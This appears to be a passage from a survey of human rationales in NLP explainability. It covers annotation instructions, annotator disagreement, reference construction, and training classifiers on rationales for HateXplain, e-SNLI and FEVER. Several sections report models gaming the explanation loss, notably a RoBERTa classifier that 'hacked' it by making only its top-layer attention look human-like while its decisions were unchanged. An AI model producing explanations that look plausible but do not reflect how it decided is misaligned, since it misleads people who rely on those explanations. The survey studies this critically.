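The four vague wordings at the top show no consistent pattern. "Critical" produced shorter highlights than "support" in one comparison and longer ones in the other three. Workers who saw long phrases as examples marked more than those who saw single words. The question about removal produced the shortest highlights on both datasets. On the film sentences, workers also agreed most when asked this question, and the examples did not improve agreement.

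These differences are large enough to affect scores. In a 20-word sentence, 21% is about four words and 45% is nine. Even if all four words are among the nine, scoring one highlight against the other gives a token F1 of 0.62. If each highlight is a single span, the IOU is 4/9 and IOU F1 is 0. Two careful people who agree completely about the most important words could get these scores just because they answered different questions.

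Chiang and Lee also scored five attribution methods against each set of highlights. Integrated gradients adds up gradients while the input changes gradually from blank to the real text, smooth gradients averages them over slightly altered copies, and occlusion hides one word at a time. Each method marked as many words as the three people had on average. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa with each person and kept the highest of the three values. These are some of the results for the film sentences:

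| Method | Words that support | Words whose removal matters | Long-phrase examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Smooth gradients | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients ranks first when people marked words whose removal matters, but third in the other two columns. The results for plain gradients hardly change, so the length of the highlights can't fully explain this shift. Occlusion scores only 0.34 against the removal highlights, even though it works by removing words. It got the same score when people extracted parts that support the answer.

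The result for integrated gradients did not hold for the commonsense questions, where plain and smooth gradients scored between 0.55 and 0.61 under every instruction and integrated gradients never exceeded 0.36. The model performed poorly on that task, with 48.5% accuracy, and the methods explained its score for the correct answer even when another answer scored higher. Marking evidence may also be less natural for such questions. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) used separate instructions for the two kinds of text, because people can easily mark positive or negative words in a review, but a request for "evidence" of a commonsense answer might confuse them. Chiang and Lee report no margins of error, and with 100 items some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

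### Wording matters less than the interface

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, found that the wording of instructions had little effect on how much people highlighted. Their 332 participants labelled the same ten film reviews and highlighted their reasons, using one of six versions of the instructions. Some were asked for "the most important words and phrases", and others for "ALL" words and phrases that suggested the label. The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the version, and the differences were not significant. With about 18 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to call a dataset exhaustive just because its annotators were asked to mark everything.

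The interface made a much bigger difference. The median participant marked 14.2% of the words when they could drag across several at once, and 5.7% when they had to click each word separately. People who could drag tended to mark phrases such as "worst movie I have seen", while those who had to click tended to mark "worst movie". When the instructions also asked only for "words", people who had to click often marked just "worst", and the median fell to 4.5%.

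The two studies are compatible. Using synonyms for "important" had little effect in either, but the question about removal gave people a different task because they had to imagine the text without each word.

Neither study tested e-SNLI, FEVER or HateXplain, but the results are relevant to all three because of their instructions. e-SNLI's rules on where workers could highlight changed with the label, so the dataset in effect combines three sets of instructions. HateXplain's annotators were told to highlight words or phrases that could justify the label, which is close to Chiang and Lee's vague "support" wording. FEVER's annotators needed "strong reason" to believe a claim, and Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, suspects that people interpret "strong" differently.

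This could happen with the FEVER claim about *No Way Out* discussed earlier. Tan lists both the sentence with the release date and the one that names the album, but the recorded human rationale left out the album's name. If one annotator selected both sentences and another selected only the one with the release date, their sentence-level F1 would be 0.67, even though both were trying to justify the same verdict.

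### How far two people's highlights overlap

People also disagree when they follow the same instructions. Sullivan and colleagues' participants almost always agreed on whether a review was positive, but Krippendorff's alpha for their highlights was only about 0.3. Under one version of the instructions, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

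HateXplain's alpha is 0.49 for highlights, slightly higher than for labels. This may be partly because annotators were justifying a label that a majority had already chosen, and partly because many of the posts contain an obvious slur.

Muscato and colleagues also measured the overlap between annotators directly. On average, two annotators both marked 35% of the words that either of them marked. By the conversion given earlier, that corresponds to a token F1 of at most 0.52. In the experiments described above, BERT's attention scored 0.497 against HateXplain's highlights and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.696. A model can therefore match the reference better than one annotator matches another. As with BLEU on e-SNLI, this doesn't mean its explanations are better than people's.

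### Majority, union and graded references

There are several ways to combine the annotators' highlights. In the post mentioned earlier that calls supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees idiots, all three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Two marked "illegal" and "liberal", and one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot".

A majority reference keeps the six words that at least two people marked, while a union reference keeps all nine that anyone marked. A graded reference weights each word by the share of people who marked it, so "immigration" gets 1, "illegal" gets 0.67 and "idiot" gets 0.33. The first step of HateXplain's original averaging uses the same weighting.

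In this post, Muscato and colleagues' model trained on majority labels and highlights marked exactly the six majority words and predicted "hateful". Their model trained on graded labels and highlights marked all nine and predicted "offensive".

| Model trained on | Token F1 against the majority | Token F1 against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Majority highlights | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Graded highlights | 0.8 | 1.0 |

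The two explanations are the same in both columns, but their ranking reverses. The majority reference also leaves out "idiot", which only the annotator who chose "offensive" had marked, so it reflects little of that annotator's view.

The rule for ties matters too, because some HateXplain posts have highlights from only two annotators. For those posts, a rule that keeps words marked by at least half of the annotators includes every word either annotator marked, while a rule that requires more than half includes only the words both marked.

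Muscato and colleagues compared these references across the whole dataset and also trained a separate model on each. One training method, masked rationale prediction, trains a model first to fill in hidden parts of the human highlights and then to predict the labels.

| Highlights used in training | Label accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.704 | 0.504 | 0.141 | 0.745 |
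| Union | 0.703 | 0.534 | 0.495 | 0.239 |

The union model scores more than three times as high as the other model on IOU F1 but less than a third as high on AUPRC, so a researcher could recommend either one, depending on which of these two standard measures the paper reported.

The table does not isolate the effect of the reference used for scoring, because the models learned from different highlights and so their explanations differ too. Muscato and colleagues also don't state plainly which reference they used to score each model's explanations.

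The union model's scores are also hard to reconcile. Its AUPRC of 0.239 is below the roughly 0.33 that ranking the words at random would give on an average post. If every post had 23 words, five of them highlighted, and the model's top five words produced the token F1 of 0.534, AUPRC could not be lower than about 0.32, even with the least favourable ordering. The two scores were therefore probably not calculated from the same selection of words and the same reference.

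Across ten combinations of training method and reference on HateXplain, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01. With only ten points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Leaving out the union model in the table raises the measured correlation to 0.18. These results don't support treating the two measures as interchangeable.

The reversal was much weaker with the study's other training method, which trains the labels and the attention weights together. Moving from majority to union highlights lowered IOU F1 from 0.539 to 0.484 and raised AUPRC from 0.753 to 0.764. The highest IOU F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, came from a model trained on randomly sampled words, which would cast doubt on the metric if the sample included words that nobody had highlighted.

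Muscato and colleagues conclude that union and graded references generally lead to better scores, but no reference was best on every measure. On the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain, for example, training on labels and attention together gave an IOU F1 of 0.716 with majority highlights and 0.321 with the union.

### The same label for different reasons

Written explanations show why people who agree on the label for a sentence pair might highlight different words. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had people label 122 pairs and explain their own choices, collecting at least ten explanations per pair. e-SNLI's workers instead explained a label they were given.

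In one pair, the speaker in the premise is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". Two people chose contradiction, one because the speaker is talking about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Only the second reason depends on the word "dead". Jiang and colleagues found very different reasons for the same label in 16 of the 122 pairs (13%).

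*LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher figure for e-SNLI itself. A trained annotator sorted the explanations for 1,002 pairs into eight types of reasoning, such as word meaning, missing information and world knowledge. In 613 pairs (61.2%), the explanations belonged to more than one type. The share was 78% for entailment pairs, 57% for contradiction pairs and 48% for neutral pairs.

This figure probably overstates how often people had different reasons. In one pair, the premise describes a person outside with a pile of coconuts, and the hypothesis puts the person near the pile. One worker wrote that "with" a pile implies "near" it, and another wrote that a person who is with the pile is near it. These are practically the same reason, but the study classed the first as word meaning and the second as world knowledge. Sorting errors would also raise the figure. If the annotator misclassified one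 explanation in ten, about 27% of pairs whose three explanations belonged to one type would appear to have more than one.

The true rate for e-SNLI may therefore be well below 61%. Jiang and colleagues' 13% isn't a reliable estimate either, because they deliberately chose mostly pairs whose label earlier annotators had disagreed on.

Highlights can hide these differences. In another e-SNLI pair, two workers highlighted exactly the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but gave different reasons. One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

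Some of the variation comes from stable personal habits. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same eight types to Jiang and colleagues' data. One annotator relied on practical knowledge of the world in 54% of explanations, while another did so in 16%. Even when all four annotators compared chose the same label, 38% of explanation pairs differed in type. Such habits are a particular concern for e-SNLI because a few workers wrote much of the dataset.

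Annotators can also give the same reason for different labels. One pair concerns an author's hunches about how agencies go wrong, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators pointed out that the text doesn't settle this, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction.

### Error or a second valid answer

Averaging several annotators should improve the reference if their disagreement is mostly error, but it discards some valid reasons if they disagree because each has a different one. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate error from valid disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for each label, giving 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons anonymized, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

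Annotators rejected or doubted 11.4% of their own reasons. In 37.6% of the sentence pairs, at least one label had no reason that its own author still accepted. Agreement on the labels (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed answers that annotators had not approved on reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 when they kept only answers that most of the other annotators accepted. Some of that last rise is expected, because removing unpopular answers tends to increase agreement. Even after this step, the average pair had 1.28 valid labels.

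The procedure doesn't always identify errors clearly. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper insert may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the other three accepted it. Annotators may also have changed their minds because they read a persuasive alternative, even if their first answer wasn't a mistake.

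Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe the possible causes with a statistical model. The answer that person i gives to item j on occasion t is

Yᵢⱼₜ = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ),

where μⱼ is the shared interpretation, δᵢⱼ is the person's own stable departure from it, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the person's general habits and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary error. Averaging over many people reduces momentary errors if they are independent. It also removes personal interpretations, and it can't correct a difficulty that misleads everyone in the same way.

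Chew and colleagues fitted versions of this model to Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied mainly between items (variance 0.55) rather than between annotators (0.09). When they defined it as an answer that the annotator later rejected, the variance was 0.00 between items and 1.41 between annotators. The second result rests on only four people, but it shows that the same data can suggest either difficult items or unreliable annotators, depending on how error is defined.

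Confidence ratings suggest that many disagreements are more than slips. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people judge each of 225 pairs from SNLI. Average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 when the vote was three to two, compared with 5.39 when everyone agreed. The same people then judged each hypothesis against the photo that the caption described. For the 170 pairs where the pattern of disagreement changed, the researchers compared each person's two explanations. In 391 cases the person kept the same label and it was clear whether the reason had changed. It had changed in 157 of these (40%). The photo had given people new evidence, so changing their reason didn't mean they had been careless, but the labels alone would not have shown the change.

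Both readings have good support, and they call for different treatment. Averaging the annotations is reasonable when annotators differ by a stray word or a slip of the mouse, but not when they mark different but complete reasons. Suppose the premise is "A man is shovelling snow" and the hypothesis is "A woman is sunbathing". Two annotators mark "man" and "woman", and a third marks "shovelling" and "sunbathing". Either pair is a good reason to call this a contradiction. The table gives the token F1 of three explanations against different references.

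| Model's highlight | Majority | Union | Closest annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| shovelling, sunbathing | 0 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| man, sunbathing | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Under the majority reference, a good reason scores 0 and a meaningless mixture scores 0.5. Under the union, both good reasons and the mixture get the same score. Only a comparison with each annotator separately gives both good reasons full credit and the mixture less. FEVER's evidence sets already work this way, since any complete set is enough. Chiang and Lee follow the same idea when they use the highest kappa.

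With this method, one careless annotator can make a bad explanation look perfect, and adding annotators makes an accidental match more likely. Researchers would therefore need to remove errors before keeping the alternatives. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round, each annotator spent about 15 hours, or 28 seconds per reason. At that pace, one person would need about 230 hours to check the three explanations for each of e-SNLI's roughly 9,800 test pairs.

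## Training models on the rationales they are scored against

Human rationales, even carefully checked ones, are a weaker test of a model that has trained on them. All three datasets include human rationales for training texts, and researchers often use them as Zaidan and colleagues did in 2007, to teach a classifier which parts of a text matter. They then score the classifier's explanations against rationales from the same dataset. A high score may mean that the classifier now bases its predictions on reasons a person would accept, or that it has learned to produce the expected words while basing its predictions on something else.

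### Adding a second loss

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the correct labels. To teach it the rationales as well, researchers add a second term:

total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss.

The explanation loss measures how far the model's explanation is from the human rationale, and the weight λ sets how much this distance counts relative to predicting the correct label. The model needs the rationales only during training and receives just the text afterwards.

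Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) train a model's attention weights to match human rationales in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. If the human rationale has k words, each of them gets a target weight of 1/k and every other word gets 0. The explanation loss is the sum of the squared differences between the target weights and the attention weights.

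In the film review from the start, the five highlighted words each have a target of 0.2. If all the attention is on "throughout", the loss is 5 × 0.2² + 1², or 1.2. Spreading the attention evenly over the eleven words lowers the loss to 0.11, and splitting it equally among the five highlighted words lowers the loss to 0. But the loss depends only on where this attention goes. In a network with many layers, information about "throughout" can reach the final prediction by other routes, so the classifier could match the highlight exactly and still rely on that word.

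Other models select some words or sentences and predict the label from those alone. Their second loss penalises a selection that differs from the annotator's.

### Better evidence for the same FEVER verdicts

Glockner and colleagues built a model of this kind for FEVER. It pairs the claim with each sentence of the page, predicts a verdict from each pair, and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. The sentence used for that prediction is the model's explanation. They trained one version on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and human-selected evidence.

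| | Verdicts only | Verdicts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IOU F1 | 75.6 | 87.3 |
| Verdict F1 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| Verdict F1 on Schuster and colleagues' balanced test | 65.1 | 67.8 |

Agreement with people rose by almost 12 points, while the verdicts improved by less than the usual variation between training runs. The best models of the two kinds gave the same verdict for 93.8% of claims. They chose the same sentence for 86% of those, so for about 13% of all claims they gave the same verdict but chose different sentences.

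The last row comes from the test in which the wording of a claim gives no clue to the verdict. A gain there would suggest that the model was using the evidence better. The evidence-trained version gained 2.7 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over three runs, so the gain could easily be chance.

On MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question is true, Glockner and colleagues examined cases where the rationale-trained model had selected the same sentence as the other model plus a second one. When the rationale-trained model judged an answer true, the shared sentence alone gave the same judgement 96.8% of the time, and the added sentence alone only 51.3%. The researchers suspect that the model may select the added sentence to satisfy the explanation loss without needing it for the task. For answers it judged false, though, the added sentence had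 more influence than the shared one.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested selectors on FEVER pages with a distracting sentence inserted. *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) gives a typical distractor for the claim that Earl Scruggs was a musician who played banjo: "manchester archer was a songwriter who played mandolin", which resembles the claim but has no bearing on it.

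| What the model selected | Trained on verdicts only | Also trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and distractor | 34% | 77% |
| Evidence only | 32% | 11% |
| Distractor only | 22% | 12% |
| Neither | 12% | 0% |

Training on rationales raised the share of pages where the model found the evidence from 66% to 88%, but it also raised the share where the model selected the distractor from 56% to 89%. The rationale-trained model was still more accurate overall (84.9% compared with 83.0%), although the distractors lowered its accuracy slightly more than the other model's. It had probably learned to select sentences that look like the claim. On ordinary FEVER pages those sentences usually are the evidence, so an agreement score would not reveal the problem.

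A model can also learn from human rationales indirectly. Yeo and colleagues trained a language inference model on a tenth of the human rationales, then used it to label evidence for training the selector. The selector was not trained on any human rationales itself, but its sentence-level F1 on FEVER was 80.1, close to the 83.4 of a selector trained on all of them. An older method that learns from verdicts alone scored 38.9 in the same comparison. Researchers who report that an explanation method had no access to the human rationales should therefore say where its training labels came from.

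### More attention to the premise in e-SNLI

DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' word selector on e-SNLI with and without the human highlights. Adding the highlights raised IOU F1 from 0.261 to 0.693, but label F1 rose only from 0.903 to 0.917. On FEVER, the same selector's IOU F1 rose from 0 to 0.218 with almost no change in its verdicts. A different system, which learned to highlight first and then to predict labels, had an IOU F1 of 0.704 on e-SNLI but a label F1 of just 0.733. DeYoung and colleagues observed that better agreement with people did not seem strongly related to better predictions.

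e-SNLI's highlighting rules make the 0.693 harder to interpret. A selector that learns to follow them could reveal the label through where it highlights, the leak that Carton, Kanoria and Tan described. DeYoung and colleagues did not test whether their selector passed on labels in this way.

Stacey and colleagues gave BERT the full sentence pair and trained it to attend to the words in e-SNLI's highlights and written explanations. When workers had highlighted only the hypothesis, they used the written explanation instead, because it often mentions the premise words that the form did not let workers highlight. Training three of the twelve sets of attention weights, called heads, in BERT's final layer worked best.

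The researchers averaged accuracy over 25 training runs and also tested the model on harder data. SNLI-hard has pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis, and MultiNLI has texts from other genres. HANS has pairs on which common shortcuts fail, and ANLI has pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. As a control, the researchers shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence.

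| Test data | Labels only | Attention trained on explanations | Attention trained on shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% | 89.50% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36% | 80.15% | 78.84% |
| MultiNLI | 72.40% | 73.28% | 71.37% |
| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% | |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% | |

The gains are small, and the gain on HANS was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, shuffling the targets as a control made the model slightly worse. The improvement must therefore depend on which words people chose, since any effect of simply constraining the attention would also appear with shuffled targets.

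Training all twelve heads also raised the share of the model's attention on the premise and the separator after it from 23% to 51%. The share rose in the layer below as well, although the explanation loss did not target that layer directly. This fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard, where a classifier has to use the premise. However, Stacey and colleagues did not check whether predictions depended more on the highlighted words.

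### HateXplain: attention and LIME disagree

Mathew and colleagues trained the attention of two networks on HateXplain's combined highlights. They explained each network's predictions with its attention weights, which the training had changed directly, and with LIME, which the training did not use.

| Network and explanation | AUPRC, labels only | AUPRC, with highlights | Comprehensiveness, labels only | Comprehensiveness, with highlights |
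|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.308 | 0.343 |
| BERT, attention | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.447 | 0.424 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.436 | 0.500 |

The agreement between the recurrent network's attention and the human highlights rose by 0.198, but agreement measured with LIME rose by only 0.035. If the network had started to rely much more on the highlighted words, the LIME score should have risen more. The comprehensiveness of its attention also hardly changed. Most of the gain therefore seems to be in the attention weights, not in how the network makes its decisions.

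BERT's agreement with people fell on both measures. Mathew and colleagues don't explain why, but they set λ to 100 because that gave the best classification, and it may not have been the best setting for agreement. When they varied λ, a larger value improved classification and agreement with people but lowered comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the words the attention marked had less effect on the prediction.

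Accuracy rose by 0.8 points for each network, which means each classified about 15 more test posts correctly. The bias results are more encouraging for BERT, which improved from 0.709 to 0.745 on the measure of whether a classifier rates an attack as more toxic than a harmless mention of a group. The paper reports that training on highlights improved every bias measure, but in its table the recurrent network's score on this one fell from 0.662 to 0.636.

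### Training a single attention head in 2025

Eilertsen and colleagues trained one attention head in BERT's eighth layer on majority highlights and used the same head as the explanation. They applied the explanation loss only to hateful and offensive posts, whereas Mathew and colleagues' targets had also pushed attention on normal posts towards equal weights. As λ (which Eilertsen and colleagues call α) rose from 0 to 100, IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572 and token F1 from 0.122 to 0.678. At their chosen value of 10, IOU F1 was 0.539, 2.4 times the best earlier result in their comparison.

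Some of that advantage may come from the number of words marked. The method's precision was 0.937 and its recall 0.579, so it marked about 62 words for every 100 in the reference. Mathew and colleagues always marked five words, close to the human average. On AUPRC, which doesn't depend on how many words are marked, the new method scored 0.753, slightly below the 0.778 that Mathew and colleagues reported for BERT trained on labels alone.

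The quality of the labels stayed almost the same across the whole range of λ. Eilertsen and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the explanations improve with little change in the labels' quality. But it also suggests that the head's attention could change enormously without much effect on the decisions. They got similar results from layers 6 to 11 and from every head, so the head they chose doesn't seem to be special. The friendly post described earlier also suggests that the attention has little effect on the decisions. The model correctly labelled the post "normal", even though the trained attention was almost entirely on a reclaimed slur that does nothing to justify that label.

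One of their examples, a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes, supports the opposite view. Training moved the attention onto the words people had highlighted, and the probability of the correct label, "hateful", rose from 7% to 39%. The model still classified the post as offensive, but its predicted probabilities had clearly changed. A single post can't show how common this is.

The bias results are mixed. The model scored 0.835 on recognising attacks on a group, compared with 0.757 for Mathew and colleagues' BERT. It scored 0.714 on separating hateful or offensive posts from normal ones when both mention a group, compared with BERT's 0.762. This score barely changed with λ in Eilertsen and colleagues' experiments, so the gap probably comes from other differences between the models.

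### What plausibility costs in accuracy

Training can also influence explanations without targeting attention. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco add a loss that rewards the model for scoring the correct class higher on the human rationale alone than on random words from the same text. They explain the predictions with LIME, which is not itself trained on the rationales.

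For each model and dataset, the researchers trained 30 versions with different weights on the two losses, then picked by eye one that seemed a good compromise. The table shows how the chosen versions' scores changed on HateXplain without its offensive posts. They reversed the sign of sufficiency, so a rise is an improvement in every column.

| Classifier | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
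|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

The two small versions of BERT lose less than a point of accuracy, but they also gain little in agreement. Logistic regression gains much more agreement but loses a lot of accuracy. The researchers picked these versions using results on the test data, so the trade-offs probably look a little better than they would on new posts.

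The large rise in sufficiency may only mean that these models became better at handling fragments of text. They were trained to predict from a few isolated words, which is also what a sufficiency test requires. Hase and colleagues tried to remove this problem by training on randomly shortened texts.

Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable for a given type of model, because training it to match human rationales more closely moves it away from the best solution for predicting labels. That is true of the training loss, but accuracy on new texts can still improve. On a set of tweets, the DistilBERT model they chose gained 1.32 points of AUPRC and lost no accuracy. Kamp and colleagues trained four models' attention on rationales from six datasets, including e-SNLI and HateXplain, and found that the effect on label prediction varied with the task and the model.

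### Checking with methods the training did not target

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested directly whether trained attention changes what a classifier relies on. They trained a version of RoBERTa on film-review sentences and applied six attribution methods. One uses the attention in the top layer, and the other five, including attention rollout, input × gradient, ALTI and DecompX, account for the whole network. The scores below measure how well each method ranks human-marked words above the rest. A random order would score 50.

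| | Labels only | Top-layer attention trained | Attention rollout forced to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| Label F1 | 92.95 | 93.56 | 90.78 |

In the middle column, the score of the method that the researchers trained more than doubled, ALTI's rose modestly, and the others hardly changed. A layer-by-layer analysis showed that the attention had become more human-like only at the top. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model "hacked" the explanation loss by keeping its other computations in lower layers, where the loss did not measure them.

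For the last column, the classifier was trained to closely match the human rationales on attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers. Every explanation method then agreed much better with people, so the classifier probably relied more on the words they had marked. But it also made more mistakes on the original data and on reviews from other sources.

Training only the top-layer attention raised F1 on full film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer training runs went badly, but the classifier's reliance on the marked words barely changed. Forcing the classifier to rely on those words lowered F1 to 89.6. These results weaken the argument that better results on new data show better reasons. Stacey and colleagues' shuffled control shows that the choice of words matters for accuracy on sentence pairs, but it doesn't show that their model bases its decisions on those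 words. The two studies also used different tasks, so the same check on e-SNLI could give a different result.

When a model predicts from a selection, the predictor never sees the unselected text, so the selection can't conceal the basis for a prediction in quite this way. These models need to be tested with distractors or with labels that the selection might reveal. For models that read the whole text, three kinds of measurement help to distinguish a change in how the model predicts from a change only in the rationale it shows. The table shows which of these measurements each study reported for its rationale-trained model.

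| Study | Attribution method left out of training | Removing words | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | | | yes |
| Mathew and colleagues | yes | yes | |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | | yes | |
| Resck and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Ferreira and colleagues | yes | | yes |

Deletion tests are informative only when researchers compare the same model with and without rationale training. Eilertsen and colleagues report a comprehensiveness score of 0.417 and compare it with 0.447 for Mathew and colleagues' BERT, but that model's explanation came from a different layer. Deng and colleagues' deletion test on FEVER shows the value of comparing versions of the same model, because it clearly distinguished two trained versions of Llama that agreed with the human evidence about equally well.

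### Should researchers train for plausibility at all?

In a later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg objected to making plausibility a goal, because an explainer built to convince people may give unfaithful justifications. Resck and colleagues reply that they change the model's decisions, never the explainer, and then explain those decisions with an independent method, LIME. This reply holds only to the extent that LIME is faithful, but it does rule out the simplest way of producing explanations that merely look convincing, which is to train the explainer to imitate people.

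*Learning to Explain* (2026) presents ExpNet, a system that learns from human rationales how to turn a classifier's attention patterns into word scores. The paper argues that plausibility, meaning agreement with human rationales, is a more principled standard than the usual faithfulness tests. Those tests remove words, which creates unnatural texts, and a network can compensate for the missing words through other pathways. Both problems are real, but agreement with human rationales still doesn't measure what the classifier used.

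ExpNet resembles the second program in the film review example, which learned to mark the words a person would mark. Unlike that program, it takes the classifier's attention as input, so its explanations could still reflect a fault in the classifier. Researchers could check this by training a classifier that depends on the word "throughout" and seeing whether ExpNet marks it.
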